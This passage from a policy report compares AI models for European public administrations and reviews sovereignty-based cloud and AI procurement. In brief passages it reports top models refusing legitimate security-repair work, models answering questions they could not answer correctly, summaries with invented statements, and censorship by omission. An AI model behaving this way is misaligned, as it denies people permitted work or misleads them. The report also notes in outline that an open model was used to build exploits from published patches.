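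| Answering expert exam questions (HLE-Diamond) | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 37% |
| Working through a command line (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | Below Kimi's score | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% |

Most of the index has little to do with the work of a ministry or a hospital, since only a quarter of it covers knowledge work. The new benchmark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) deliberately leaves out government because the team expects the most capable models to matter more elsewhere. Mistral Small 4's score of only 4 on the index does not show that it would write poor appointment letters. The canton of Ticino got good translations from an Apertus model with 8 billion parameters.

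**Routine tasks.** GDP.pdf, the general test closest to office work, asks models questions about professional documents in ten fields. It has 100 documents with 4,592 pages and 1,275 marking criteria (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A model passes a task only if it meets every criterion, and in September the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 33%. A model can meet most criteria and still have a low pass rate. With about 13 criteria per task, a model that met each one 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only a third of the tasks. The strict standard suits case files, because a summary that omits an allergy is inadequate even if its other twelve points are correct.

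Studies of public-sector work suggest that a model's size and price are poor guides to its performance. In February 2026 the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, published CitizenQuery-UK, a set of more than 22,000 questions of the kind people ask about public services, with answers taken from the government's website. Smaller models performed comparably to much larger closed ones. Most of the models rarely declined to answer, even when they could not answer correctly, which is dangerous in an office that advises people on benefits.

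A high score on general benchmarks does not guarantee that a model summarises faithfully. In late 2025 the American company Vectara had models summarise more than 7,700 articles and checked each summary against its source. Several of the strongest reasoning models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, added unsupported statements in more than 10% of their summaries, and some smaller models did better. Newer versions may have improved.

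Legal work is harder for the models. LEXam, a benchmark that researchers in Switzerland published in 2025, contains 4,886 questions in English and German from 340 law exams. The models struggled most with open questions that required several steps of legal reasoning. The jurisdiction also matters, because a model from any developer may handle Slovenian social security law poorly even if it was trained on thousands of American judgments.

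Errors accumulate when a model works by itself for hours. The table suggests that the best closed models are well ahead on most such work, but even they need supervision. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee. A public body that wanted an agent to process applications from start to finish would have to wait for better models or check all of the agent's work, whichever of the four routes it chose.

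**Cyber defence.** Open models lag further behind here. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. The US government's CAISI agreed that it was probably the most capable open model in this field at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for its successor, GLM-5.3.

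A few months can decide whether a hospital or an attacker finds a flaw first, but the best closed models sometimes refuse security work. Mistral reports that a preview of its model scored 82% on a test of reproducing and then repairing real security flaws, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. A security team that met such refusals during an attack would gain nothing from the stronger model. Mistral also describes its model as the leading open one in defensive security, but its own chart of Artificial Analysis' Cyber Index shows it at 51%, behind two Chinese models at 56% and 57%.

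Attackers can download the same models. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. The hospital's best protection is to install updates quickly, whichever model it buys.

### Smaller European languages

Researchers build multilingual tests in two main ways, and the cheaper is to translate an English test. In 2024 a German-led team used automatic translation to put five well-known benchmarks into 20 other European languages and compared 40 models on them. Every language gets the same questions, so the scores are comparable, but translation mistakes can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. The questions also keep their American subject matter. A study of MMLU, a popular general-knowledge test, found that 28% of its questions depended on knowledge of a particular culture.

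The alternative is to collect original material. INCLUDE, a test by researchers at EPFL and elsewhere, takes its questions from local school, professional and licensing exams in 44 languages. It comes closer to what a national administration needs, but its Greek and Finnish scores are not comparable because the exams differ.

Neither kind of test shows whether a model writes well. Irish-BLiMP (2025) tests grammar with 1,020 pairs of Irish sentences, one correct and one with an error. Fluent speakers chose the correct sentence 90.1% of the time, and the best model, GPT-5, did so 73.5% of the time. Open models scored 18 points lower than closed ones on average. A Maltese study from the same year tested 55 models on 11 tasks. Many did poorly, especially at writing, and small models that the researchers had trained for one task often did better than large general ones.

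Both studies predate the current models and so cannot rank them. They suggest that an authority in Malta or Ireland should expect a larger loss in performance from choosing an open model than an authority in France. They also suggest a remedy, which is to train a small model further on the authority's own texts, as route D allows.

Publicly funded developers such as the EuroLLM team focus on these languages. About 40% of the training data for Apertus is in languages other than English. The Latvian company Tilde trained TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion parameters, using EU supercomputer time it won in a Commission competition. Tilde's reviewers found up to ten times fewer language errors in TildeOpen's output than in that of the leading open models they compared it with. Tilde ran this comparison itself, and the error count does not measure whether a summary is complete, but no other approach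 has shown a comparable gain for Baltic languages.

Mistral says it used text in more than 160 languages, including every official EU language, to train Mistral Large 4. Buyers also need to know how well the model performs in each language, and EuroEval, a public leaderboard that began with the Scandinavian languages, is a useful first check. It tests models separately in each language on tasks such as grammar, reading comprehension and summarising, and repeats each test on ten resampled datasets to show how uncertain the score is.

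Text in smaller languages can also take more memory and money to process, because words from a language that was rare in training usually break into more tokens. If a case file of 20,000 tokens in English took 30,000 in Estonian, the larger Apertus would need about 9.9 GB of working memory for it instead of 6.6 GB, and a supplier that charges per token would charge 50% more.

### Whether a model's origin carries its values

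Supporters of European models often argue that a model absorbs the values of the society that produced it. Experiments support part of this claim.

To avoid asking for opinions directly, researchers at Ghent University asked 17 models to describe more than 4,000 political figures in English and Chinese, and then asked the same models how favourable each description was. Western and Chinese models differed in how favourably they described people on opposing sides of geopolitical conflicts. The same model's descriptions also differed in favourability between the two languages, and Western models differed from one another on figures associated with equality and inclusion.

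A model's country of origin most clearly affects what it refuses to answer. In a 2026 study, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused under 3%. A second Ghent study compared 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia in the six official languages of the United Nations. It found some censorship in models from all three, mostly on subjects sensitive in the developer's home country. Models sometimes refused to answer and sometimes left out information without saying so.

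A model's origin is no longer decisive once others can retrain its weights. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity trained DeepSeek-R1 further to answer questions it had avoided, and published the resulting model. A European institution could do the same.

A model's origin has made little difference to its political leaning. David Rozado gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 models in 2024, including American ones, Mistral's and Alibaba's, and most came out left of centre. In a German study, larger models agreed most with left-leaning parties on the questions of a voting-advice website for the 2024 European election, while smaller ones tended to stay neutral, especially in English. But a team led by Paul Röttger showed that such questionnaires are fragile, because models often change their answers when the researcher rephrases a statement or no longer forces them to choose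 from a list.

In 2023, Anthropic researchers compared a model's answers with surveys from many countries. The answers were closest to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries, and translating the questions into another language did not necessarily bring the answers closer to the views of its speakers.

None of these experiments measures "European values" in the sense of EU law, such as human dignity, equality and the rule of law. Parties of the left and the right both accept those values, so a left-leaning score does not indicate whether a model respects them. Mistral is also almost the only European developer in these comparisons, so they cannot show whether a difference comes from Mistral being European, from its training data or from its managers' choices. European models can also have mixed origins, as with EuroLLM, which learned partly from the output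 of Chinese and American models.

The evidence gives public bodies reason to be cautious about using Chinese models on refugees' files, but it does not justify assuming that a European model will treat patients more fairly. Testing the model on files that differ only in the patient's name or nationality would show whether it does.

### A test the authority can run itself

Public benchmarks can help the health authority choose two or three candidates, but it needs a blind test to find out whether the gap matters for its own files. The Australian corporate regulator ran a simple one in 2024, in which staff and Meta's Llama 2 model summarised the same submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Reviewers who did not know which was which gave the human summaries 81% and the model's 47%. Llama 2 is long obsolete, but the test's design is sound. If the authority includes its own staff in the comparison,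 it can avoid expecting more of the software than people achieve.

Suppose the authority is choosing between a closed American model and an open one. An employee who will not mark the summaries draws anonymised files at random. Both models summarise every file, with the settings the authority would use and at the price it would pay. The employee removes anything that reveals which model wrote a summary, such as typical formatting, and shuffles the order. Two clinicians mark each summary separately, and a third settles disagreements.

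The authority should write down the types of error and the pass mark before anyone sees a summary, because it is tempting to excuse the errors of a model one already likes.

| Type of error | Example | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | A missing allergy, a wrong dose, an invented diagnosis | The rate is below 5%, and the open model's is less than 3 percentage points above the closed one's, each with 95% confidence |
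| Moderate | A missing referral, a wrong date | Average correction time at most one minute longer |
| Minor | Clumsy wording | Noted, but does not decide |

The sample size depends on the pass mark. If the two models are equally good, and on 5% of the files one makes a serious error and the other doesn't, the authority needs about 350 files for an 80% chance of showing that the open model is within 3 percentage points of the other. For a margin of 2 points it needs about 770. If two clinicians each spend ten minutes on every summary, checking both models on 350 files takes 233 hours and costs about €9,300. That is worth paying if an extra minute of correction per letter can cost almost €1.5 million a year, as in the earlier example.

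Suppose the closed model makes serious errors in 7 files and the open model in 10, with 2 files in common. The difference is 3 files, or 0.9 percentage points. Allowing for chance, the true difference is probably no more than 2.6 points, so the open model passes. Its own error rate of 2.9% is also below 5% with enough confidence. If the open model instead made serious errors in 16 files, with the same overlap, the true difference could be as large as 4.6 points, and it would fail.

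Averages can hide a group for whom the model works badly. If a tenth of the files are in a minority language, a random sample of 350 contains only about 35 of them. Even if the model made no serious errors on those, its true serious error rate for that language could still be 8%. The authority should therefore draw extra files from such groups and report their results separately, which also gives it evidence for its fundamental rights impact assessment.

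If the test decides an award, the tender has to announce the method and its weight in advance, but not the test files, which should stay secret, as in the private benchmarks. The authority should send the files only to services that do not keep prompts. It can then reuse the test on every new version and on the backup model in its exit plan.

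## What public bodies have bought, and whether it changes the market

In October 2025 the European Commission invited bids to supply the EU institutions with cloud services, worth up to €180 million over six years. It used the purchase to test the sovereignty scoring method in its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025). CADA's four levels later drew on this method. The framework also assesses who develops the AI in a service, which CADA's levels mostly leave out.

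### How the Commission scores sovereignty

The framework has eight objectives, and each bid receives a grade and points on each. The grade, called a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL), runs from 0 to 4. At SEAL-1, EU law applies in theory, but a non-EU company has exclusive control. At SEAL-2, EU law is enforceable, but the service still depends heavily on non-EU technology. At SEAL-3, non-EU companies have only marginal control, and at SEAL-4 the service has no critical dependence on them. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* explains that a bid's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any objective. The Commission set SEAL-2 as the minimum, so falling below it on a single objective eliminated a bid.

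The Commission uses the points to calculate a Sovereignty Score, which helps to rank the remaining bids. For each objective, it divides the points a bid won by the maximum and multiplies the result by the objective's weight. It then adds up the eight results. The table shows an invented bid from a European cloud company that uses its own software, American chips and a closed American model. Each objective in the example is worth up to 100 points.

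| Objective | What the Commission looks at | Weight | Points | Adds to score | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Where the company's decisions and money come from | 15% | 80 | 12 | 3 |
| Legal | Exposure to non-EU law | 10% | 90 | 9 | 3 |
| Data and AI | Who holds the keys, where data goes, who develops the AI | 10% | 50 | 5 | 2 |
| Operational | Whether EU staff can run the service and customers can leave it | 15% | 80 | 12 | 3 |
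| Supply chain | Origin of hardware and software | 20% | 55 | 11 | 3 |
| Technology | Open standards, open source, documentation | 15% | 60 | 9 | 3 |
| Security | Certificates, and who monitors the service | 10% | 90 | 9 | 3 |
| Environment | Energy, recycling, emissions | 5% | 80 | 4 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **100%** | | **71** | **2** |

This bid misses SEAL-3 because it uses an American model, and the guidance reserves that level on data and AI for services with "EU design AI". Control over AI models is one of four factors under the data and AI objective, so if all four count equally, switching to a European model would add at most 25 points on that objective and 2.5 to the bid's overall score. But the switch would raise the bid's overall level from SEAL-2 to SEAL-3.

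The model's origin therefore hardly affects the ranking but could determine whether a bid is admitted. A health authority that copied the framework and set the minimum at SEAL-3 might unintentionally exclude every American model, including those hosted by European companies.

In the Commission's own tender, a difference of 2.5 points on the Sovereignty Score would have been worth less than 1.75 points out of 100 in the award. The score was only one part of the quality mark, and quality made up 70% of the award and price 30%, according to the Publications Office of the EU's *Multiple Sourcing of EU Sovereign IaaS/PaaS Cloud Services* (2026).

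The method takes a lot of work. The guidance lists 43 questions, of which 19 apply separately to every technical layer of the service. The European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026) lists 48 criteria. If a buyer examined six layers and asked the other 24 questions once, it would have to assess 138 answers from every bidder. The Commission relied on bidders' own declarations and admits that checking them took significant effort. It has a department for digital services to do this, while a regional health authority might have one lawyer and one engineer.

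Self-assessment also lets a supplier publish a flattering score before any buyer has checked it. European Cloud (2026) reports that the cloud company Safespring gave itself 86.25%, while acknowledging that it depended on hardware from outside the EU.

The Commission also concedes that SEAL-4 is not currently a useful grade, because every provider needs foreign chips. It would like to relax the requirement temporarily so that the grade can distinguish, for example, a company that is open to a hostile takeover from one that is not.

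### The winners of April 2026

The European Commission awarded four contracts, partly to avoid depending on one provider. Its *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) lists the companies and their levels.

| Lead company | Relies on | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Post Telecom (Luxembourg) | OVHcloud and Clever Cloud, both French | SEAL-3 |
| STACKIT (Germany) | Its own technology; part of the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl | SEAL-3 |
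| Scaleway (France) | Its own technology; part of the telecoms group Iliad | SEAL-3 |
| Proximus (Belgium) | S3NS, Clarence and Mistral, in an environment based on Google's cloud technology | SEAL-2 |

Proximus's group is the only one that lists a European model developer, Mistral, as a partner, and it has the lowest grade, SEAL-2, because of the cloud it uses. A buyer who got a Mistral model through this contract would be running it on Google's technology with European operators. According to the guidance, a SEAL-2 service would keep running if the foreign supplier broke off relations, but would lose access to updates and security patches. The head of the French cybersecurity agency described the same weakness in S3NS.

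The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026) interprets the choice of Proximus as a sign that non-European technology can qualify as sovereign under strict enough governance. The Commission agrees and presents this as a success of the method.

The grade for the Post Telecom group is harder to understand. The guidance describes SEAL-3 on the legal objective as "complete insulation guaranteeing the inapplicability of non-EU legislation". Yet OVHcloud, one of the group's partners, is fighting a Canadian court order for customer data held in Europe. The Commission may have judged the service it was buying separate enough from OVHcloud's Canadian business, but "complete" still seems too strong.

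The Commission found that all four groups offered a high technical standard for the services it wanted, with strong security ratings, and concluded that EU providers "are closing the gap". Ströbele Romero reports that it was also satisfied with the prices. The Commission's announcement includes neither prices nor a comparison with an American hyperscaler, so outsiders cannot tell how much extra, if anything, it paid for sovereignty.

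The €180 million is a ceiling for all four contracts together, and any one of them could in principle use all of it. No supplier is sure of receiving anything until an EU institution places an order.

### What the EU institutions use for AI

The European Commission launched GPT@EC, an AI assistant for its staff, in October 2024. In the Commission's announcement, *Commission launches new general-purpose AI tool* (2024), Johannes Hahn, then the budget commissioner, praised it for keeping access to Commission information under the institution's control. Staff can choose from several models suited to different tasks and levels of sensitivity.

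According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *GPT@EC at the EDPS* (2026), as of May the assistant ran OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, Mistral's models on Mistral's own infrastructure, and other models on Amazon's cloud or the Commission's servers. It thus offered routes B, C and D through a single login.

The Commission has reduced what the American companies can see. It had the cloud provider's abuse monitoring switched off and scans prompts and answers on its own servers instead. The cloud companies process the text in memory without storing it, while the Commission keeps encrypted logs for up to a year. If a user marks a conversation as sensitive, the system never saves it in the chat history. These are close to the best terms available on route B, though the prompts are still readable on American-run machines while the model processes them.

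The data protection supervisor, which found the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 unlawful in 2024, now lets its own staff use GPT@EC, including for investigations. They must review anything the tool produces and may not use it to make decisions about people.

Smaller institutions can buy access from the Commission but may not get the full choice of models. The European Ombudsman's *Use of the GPT@EC from the European Commission in the EO Office* (2025) lists a single model for its pilot project, OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud. It describes the use as "restricted only to in-house LLMs", even though the model, unlike the login and logs, is not in-house. Staff at other public bodies may easily make the same mistake when an American service carries a familiar logo.

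There is little sign that the Commission chose these models through a competition between developers. The Italian journalist Luca Zorloni requested the contracts in June 2026, and the documents he received (Zorloni, 2026) include a cloud contract from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and several order forms under a framework contract for software products, maintenance and support. If these pay for the assistant, as his request implies, the Commission added AI to contracts it already had. That is quick and legal, but it favours the companies that won the earlier competition.

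Members of the European Parliament and their staff were drafting speeches and amendments with public chatbots, so the administration built its own platform, the EPGenAI Hub, to stop them pasting draft laws into outside tools (The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI*). According to TechRadar's *Parliament has not been immune to AI slop*, the hub offers open models from Meta, OpenAI and Mistral as well as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, partly on Parliament's own infrastructure and partly on external hosting.

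The Parliament did little testing before an earlier purchase, when it chose Claude on Amazon's cloud for a public tool that answers questions about its archives. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, obtained the test documents, which show that the Parliament used thirty questions in French. In one answer, Claude named the first president as "Robert Schuman 7", which is probably the address of a Brussels café (ICCL's *How not to deploy generative AI*). Anthropic describes the tool's accuracy as high, but thirty questions are too few to confirm that, because even thirty correct answers would be consistent with a true error rate of almost 10%.

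The Commission's translation department chose Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B as the base for its own model as part of the Commission's focus on European technology, according to Slator. The department also had a practical reason to build its own model, because general models learn little from smaller languages. Latvian makes up 0.09% of Common Crawl, a widely used collection of web pages, and Maltese 0.03%, according to the European Commission. The department could fill the gap with its own translations. But the base model, released in December 2023, was two and a half years old when the Commission published its version.

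### National choices

**France's** armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with the French company Mistral in December 2025. It gives all the ministry's services, and bodies such as the atomic energy commission, access to Mistral's models and software. The models run on French infrastructure, and the ministry said it wanted to keep control of its data and tools. Military data is the easiest case for choosing a European supplier. Neither Mistral nor the ministry has published results showing how well the models work there.

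France's civilian administration built an assistant, Albert, from open models by Meta and Mistral. In April 2024 Gabriel Attal, then prime minister, presented it as a tool to help staff in the public-service centres where citizens get advice on benefits and paperwork. The trial did not lead to a national rollout in the centres. The state's digital directorate has since turned Albert into a shared service that ministries use to connect their own software to open models, and has worked with Mistral to test a general assistant for officials. Building Albert in-house gave the state control of the technology but did not make the assistant useful to advisers in the centres.

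**Germany** has pursued several approaches at once. The federal IT centre runs open models in its own data centres for federal authorities, on a platform called KIPITZ. In 2023, the state of Baden-Württemberg began developing a writing assistant, F13, with the German company Aleph Alpha. SAP and OpenAI's plan for Delos Cloud is only an offer so far, and it is unclear from the announcement how many authorities will accept it.

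**The Netherlands** funded the development of a model instead of buying one. In 2023 the economic affairs ministry granted €13.5 million for GPT-NL, a language model that the research organisation TNO is developing with the national forensic institute and SURF, the universities' IT cooperative. The developers train it from scratch on data they have permission to use, and Dutch news publishers have agreed to supply their archives in return for a share of the income. This addresses the concern about unlawful training data more fully than any other case, but the grant did not oblige any ministry to become a customer. Separately, the Dutch government signed a framework agreement with STACKIT for cloud services and said it would reduce dependence on non-European suppliers, according to The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026).

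Estonia chose a closed American model for its schools. In February 2025 it announced that secondary schools would receive ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for education, beginning with about 20,000 pupils and 3,000 teachers. A foundation financed by the state and private companies runs the programme. The education minister, Kristina Kallas, defended it by arguing that pupils were already using such tools and that schools should teach them to do so well. That is a reasonable argument about education, but it does not deal with dependence, since a whole year group will learn to work with one company's product.

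| Buyer | Model and host | How the buyer obtained it | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission (GPT@EC) | OpenAI, Mistral and others; Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and its own servers | Apparently under existing contracts | Keeping control of information |
| French armed forces | Mistral; French infrastructure | Framework agreement | Control of data and tools |
| French civil service (Albert) | Adapted open models; hosting under state control | Built in-house | A state tool for official work |
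| Baden-Württemberg (F13) | Aleph Alpha at first | Joint development | A German supplier for official documents |
| Netherlands (GPT-NL) | Trained from scratch; Dutch research computers | €13.5 million grant | Lawful data and transparency |
| Estonian schools | ChatGPT Edu; OpenAI | Public-private programme | Pupils already use such tools |

These cases are chosen for contrast, so the table does not show how common each approach is. The Joint Research Centre tracks more than 200 uses of generative AI in European public administrations, most of which attract no press coverage.

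### A promise to leave that took years

France's Health Data Hub is the closest real parallel to the health authority. It gives researchers access to national health data, and in 2019 it put its platform on Microsoft's cloud without a specific competition. The Hub argued that no French provider then met its technical and security requirements.

In November 2020, after legal challenges, the health minister promised to move the data off Microsoft's platform within about two years, but the state did not open a competition for a replacement until 2025. The migration was difficult partly because the Hub had built its tools on Microsoft's services, so leaving became harder with each year of successful use. This case concerns a cloud service, but an AI assistant built on a supplier's own tools would create the same problem. The Hub's original reason may well have been correct in 2019, but nobody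 was required to check by a set date whether it still was.

### What decided these purchases

Public buyers' stated criteria are a poor guide to what they buy. The Commission wrote Europe's most elaborate sovereignty test for its cloud purchases while giving its staff models from the American company OpenAI on Azure. The two decisions are compatible if staff keep sensitive material out of the OpenAI models, but they still suggest that the Commission gave sovereignty less weight where the European alternative was weaker or less convenient.

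French ministries also differed. In March 2025 the education ministry awarded a framework contract for Microsoft products worth up to €152 million over four years. A Senate inquiry into procurement criticised the award. The contract's ceiling averages €38 million a year, more than the €30 million a year that the Commission's sovereign cloud contract allows for all four winners and all EU institutions together.

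Existing contracts seem to explain more of these purchases than any policy does. They account for the education ministry's purchase and probably for GPT@EC. The sensitivity of the data best explains the French armed forces' choice. Elsewhere, institutions adopted AI after their staff, or in Estonia their pupils, had already started using it.

Research with public employees supports that last point. The European Commission's *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026) summarises a Joint Research Centre study, based on 31 interviews in eight administrations, which found that civil servants often used commercial tools outside official channels because these saved them time. When this happens, employees have already chosen a free and familiar model before the contracting authority starts its tender. Interviews in eight administrations cannot show how widespread this is. There seems to be no published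 survey that asks a representative group of contracting authorities why they chose a particular AI model.

In July, Computer Weekly's *Europe's sovereignty ambitions stall at the procurement desk* (2026) reported the argument, made at a Munich conference, that the technology exists and that purchasing decisions will determine whether EU laws change anything. The conference was held by Nextcloud, a German company that sells open-source alternatives to American office software and benefits if people believe this. Still, the argument fits Open Future's finding that buyers lack political will, guidance and expertise, as well as what a Luxembourg ministry told bidders in 2024. Asked whether it preferred open or proprietary models for a study, the ministry answered that bidders should consider the leading ones of both kinds. For hosting, it named data protection, integration and total cost (GovTech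 Lab). A supplier's nationality was not among the factors, and including it would have been risky under the procurement rules.

Good criteria may also not be enough because many tenders attract only one bidder. In 2023 the European Court of Auditors reported that the share of EU procurement procedures with a single bidder had risen from 23.5% in 2011 to 41.8% in 2021. The figures cover all kinds of purchases, including roads and cleaning. But a scoring formula has no effect when there is only one bid, and a small European developer is unlikely to spend weeks answering 138 questions for a contract it expects to lose.

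There are signs of change in cloud procurement. Denmark's state railway operator, Swiss federal bodies and Germany's public broadcasters are among the buyers that have recently included sovereignty requirements, according to a Reuters report carried by The News International. Some of the industry executives who call this a trend sell sovereign clouds, and none of the purchases named in the report is for an AI model.

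### Whether public money builds suppliers

Advocates of European preference expect public contracts to turn small suppliers into large ones, and general research on procurement gives this some support. A 2015 study of Brazilian firms by the economists Ferraz, Finan and Szerman compared winners of close government auctions with firms that narrowly lost. Winning at least one contract in a quarter raised a firm's growth by 2.2 percentage points in that quarter, and the effect outlasted the contract. But most of these firms sold ordinary goods. A model developer has to pay for chips, data and researchers before it has anything to sell, so a series of small orders helps it less.

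The amounts are also small. Spread evenly, the Commission's €180 million comes to €30 million a year, or €7.5 million for each of the four groups. The €30 million is 0.3% of what European governments and the Commission spend each year with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to an estimate by OVHcloud's head. Moving one percentage point of Europe's €61 billion cloud market to European providers would take €610 million a year, about twenty times the contract's annual ceiling.

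Scaleway argues that the money does more good than its size suggests. Its chief executive, Damien Lucas, is quoted in Compare the Cloud's *Scaleway wins EU Commission's sovereign cloud DPS* as saying that 68 cents of each euro spent with Scaleway is reinvested in the European economy, compared with about 20 cents for the international hyperscalers. If all four winners matched Scaleway's share and EU institutions spent the full amount, an extra €86 million would stay in Europe over six years. The 68 cents is Scaleway's own figure, and it is probably too high for Proximus, whose partners presumably pay Google for technology.

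European model developers do not appear to publish how much of their revenue comes from public bodies, so outsiders cannot tell how much they depend on the state. Mistral raised €3 billion in its latest funding round, a hundred times the annual ceiling of the Commission's contract, although its growth is often cited as a success of European demand.

Aleph Alpha is the clearest example of the limits of public contracts. Baden-Württemberg was an early and loyal customer, and in November 2023 the company announced more than $500 million in funding from German industry. Less than a year later its founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg that having a European language model was no longer enough as a business model. The company turned to helping customers use AI, including models developed by others. Its public contract had given it a reference and some income, but not enough to keep up with companies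 spending billions.

France had already tried supplying capital. In 2012 the state committed €150 million to two new cloud companies, Cloudwatt and Numergy, each with large French firms as partners. Neither won enough customers. The telecoms companies Orange and SFR took them over within about four years, and Orange closed Cloudwatt in 2020. EuroStack's supporters could fairly argue that the companies failed because the government funded them and then bought elsewhere, but it is equally possible that their services were not good enough.

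**Gaia-X** is the best-known European effort. The German and French governments launched it in 2019 and 2020 as a federation in which many providers would follow common rules, so that customers could combine their services and move data between them. It neither bought nor sold services itself. Twenty-two French and German companies and organisations founded its Brussels-based association, which soon admitted Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei. Scaleway, a founding member, announced in November 2021 that it was leaving because it thought the hyperscalers' presence was diverting the project from its purpose. Nextcloud's founder, Frank Karlitschek, has called Gaia-X a "paper monster".

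European providers' market share kept falling after Gaia-X began, and has been roughly flat since 2022. This is weak evidence that Gaia-X failed, because a set of rules with no purchasing budget could hardly have changed a market of that size, and the share might have fallen further without it. Gaia-X's clearest effect on procurement is that the Commission's framework lists its policy rules and architecture among its sources, so some of its ideas reached a tender about six years after the project started.

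Nobody can yet separate the effect of public buying from that of other events in these years. The American order of June 2026 and private investment in AI would have helped European suppliers even if no government had signed a contract. A fair test would follow the Brazilian study and compare, over several years, companies that narrowly won a sovereign contract with those that narrowly lost. One tender with four winners provides far too few cases for that now.

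Official records would not show which models public bodies buy. The notice for the Commission's cloud contract lists it under "IT services: consulting, software development, Internet and support", and a contract for an AI assistant could carry the same label. Researchers could begin to measure the effect on the market if contracting authorities had to name the model and its host in each award notice, and if the Commission published the orders that each of its four suppliers receives.
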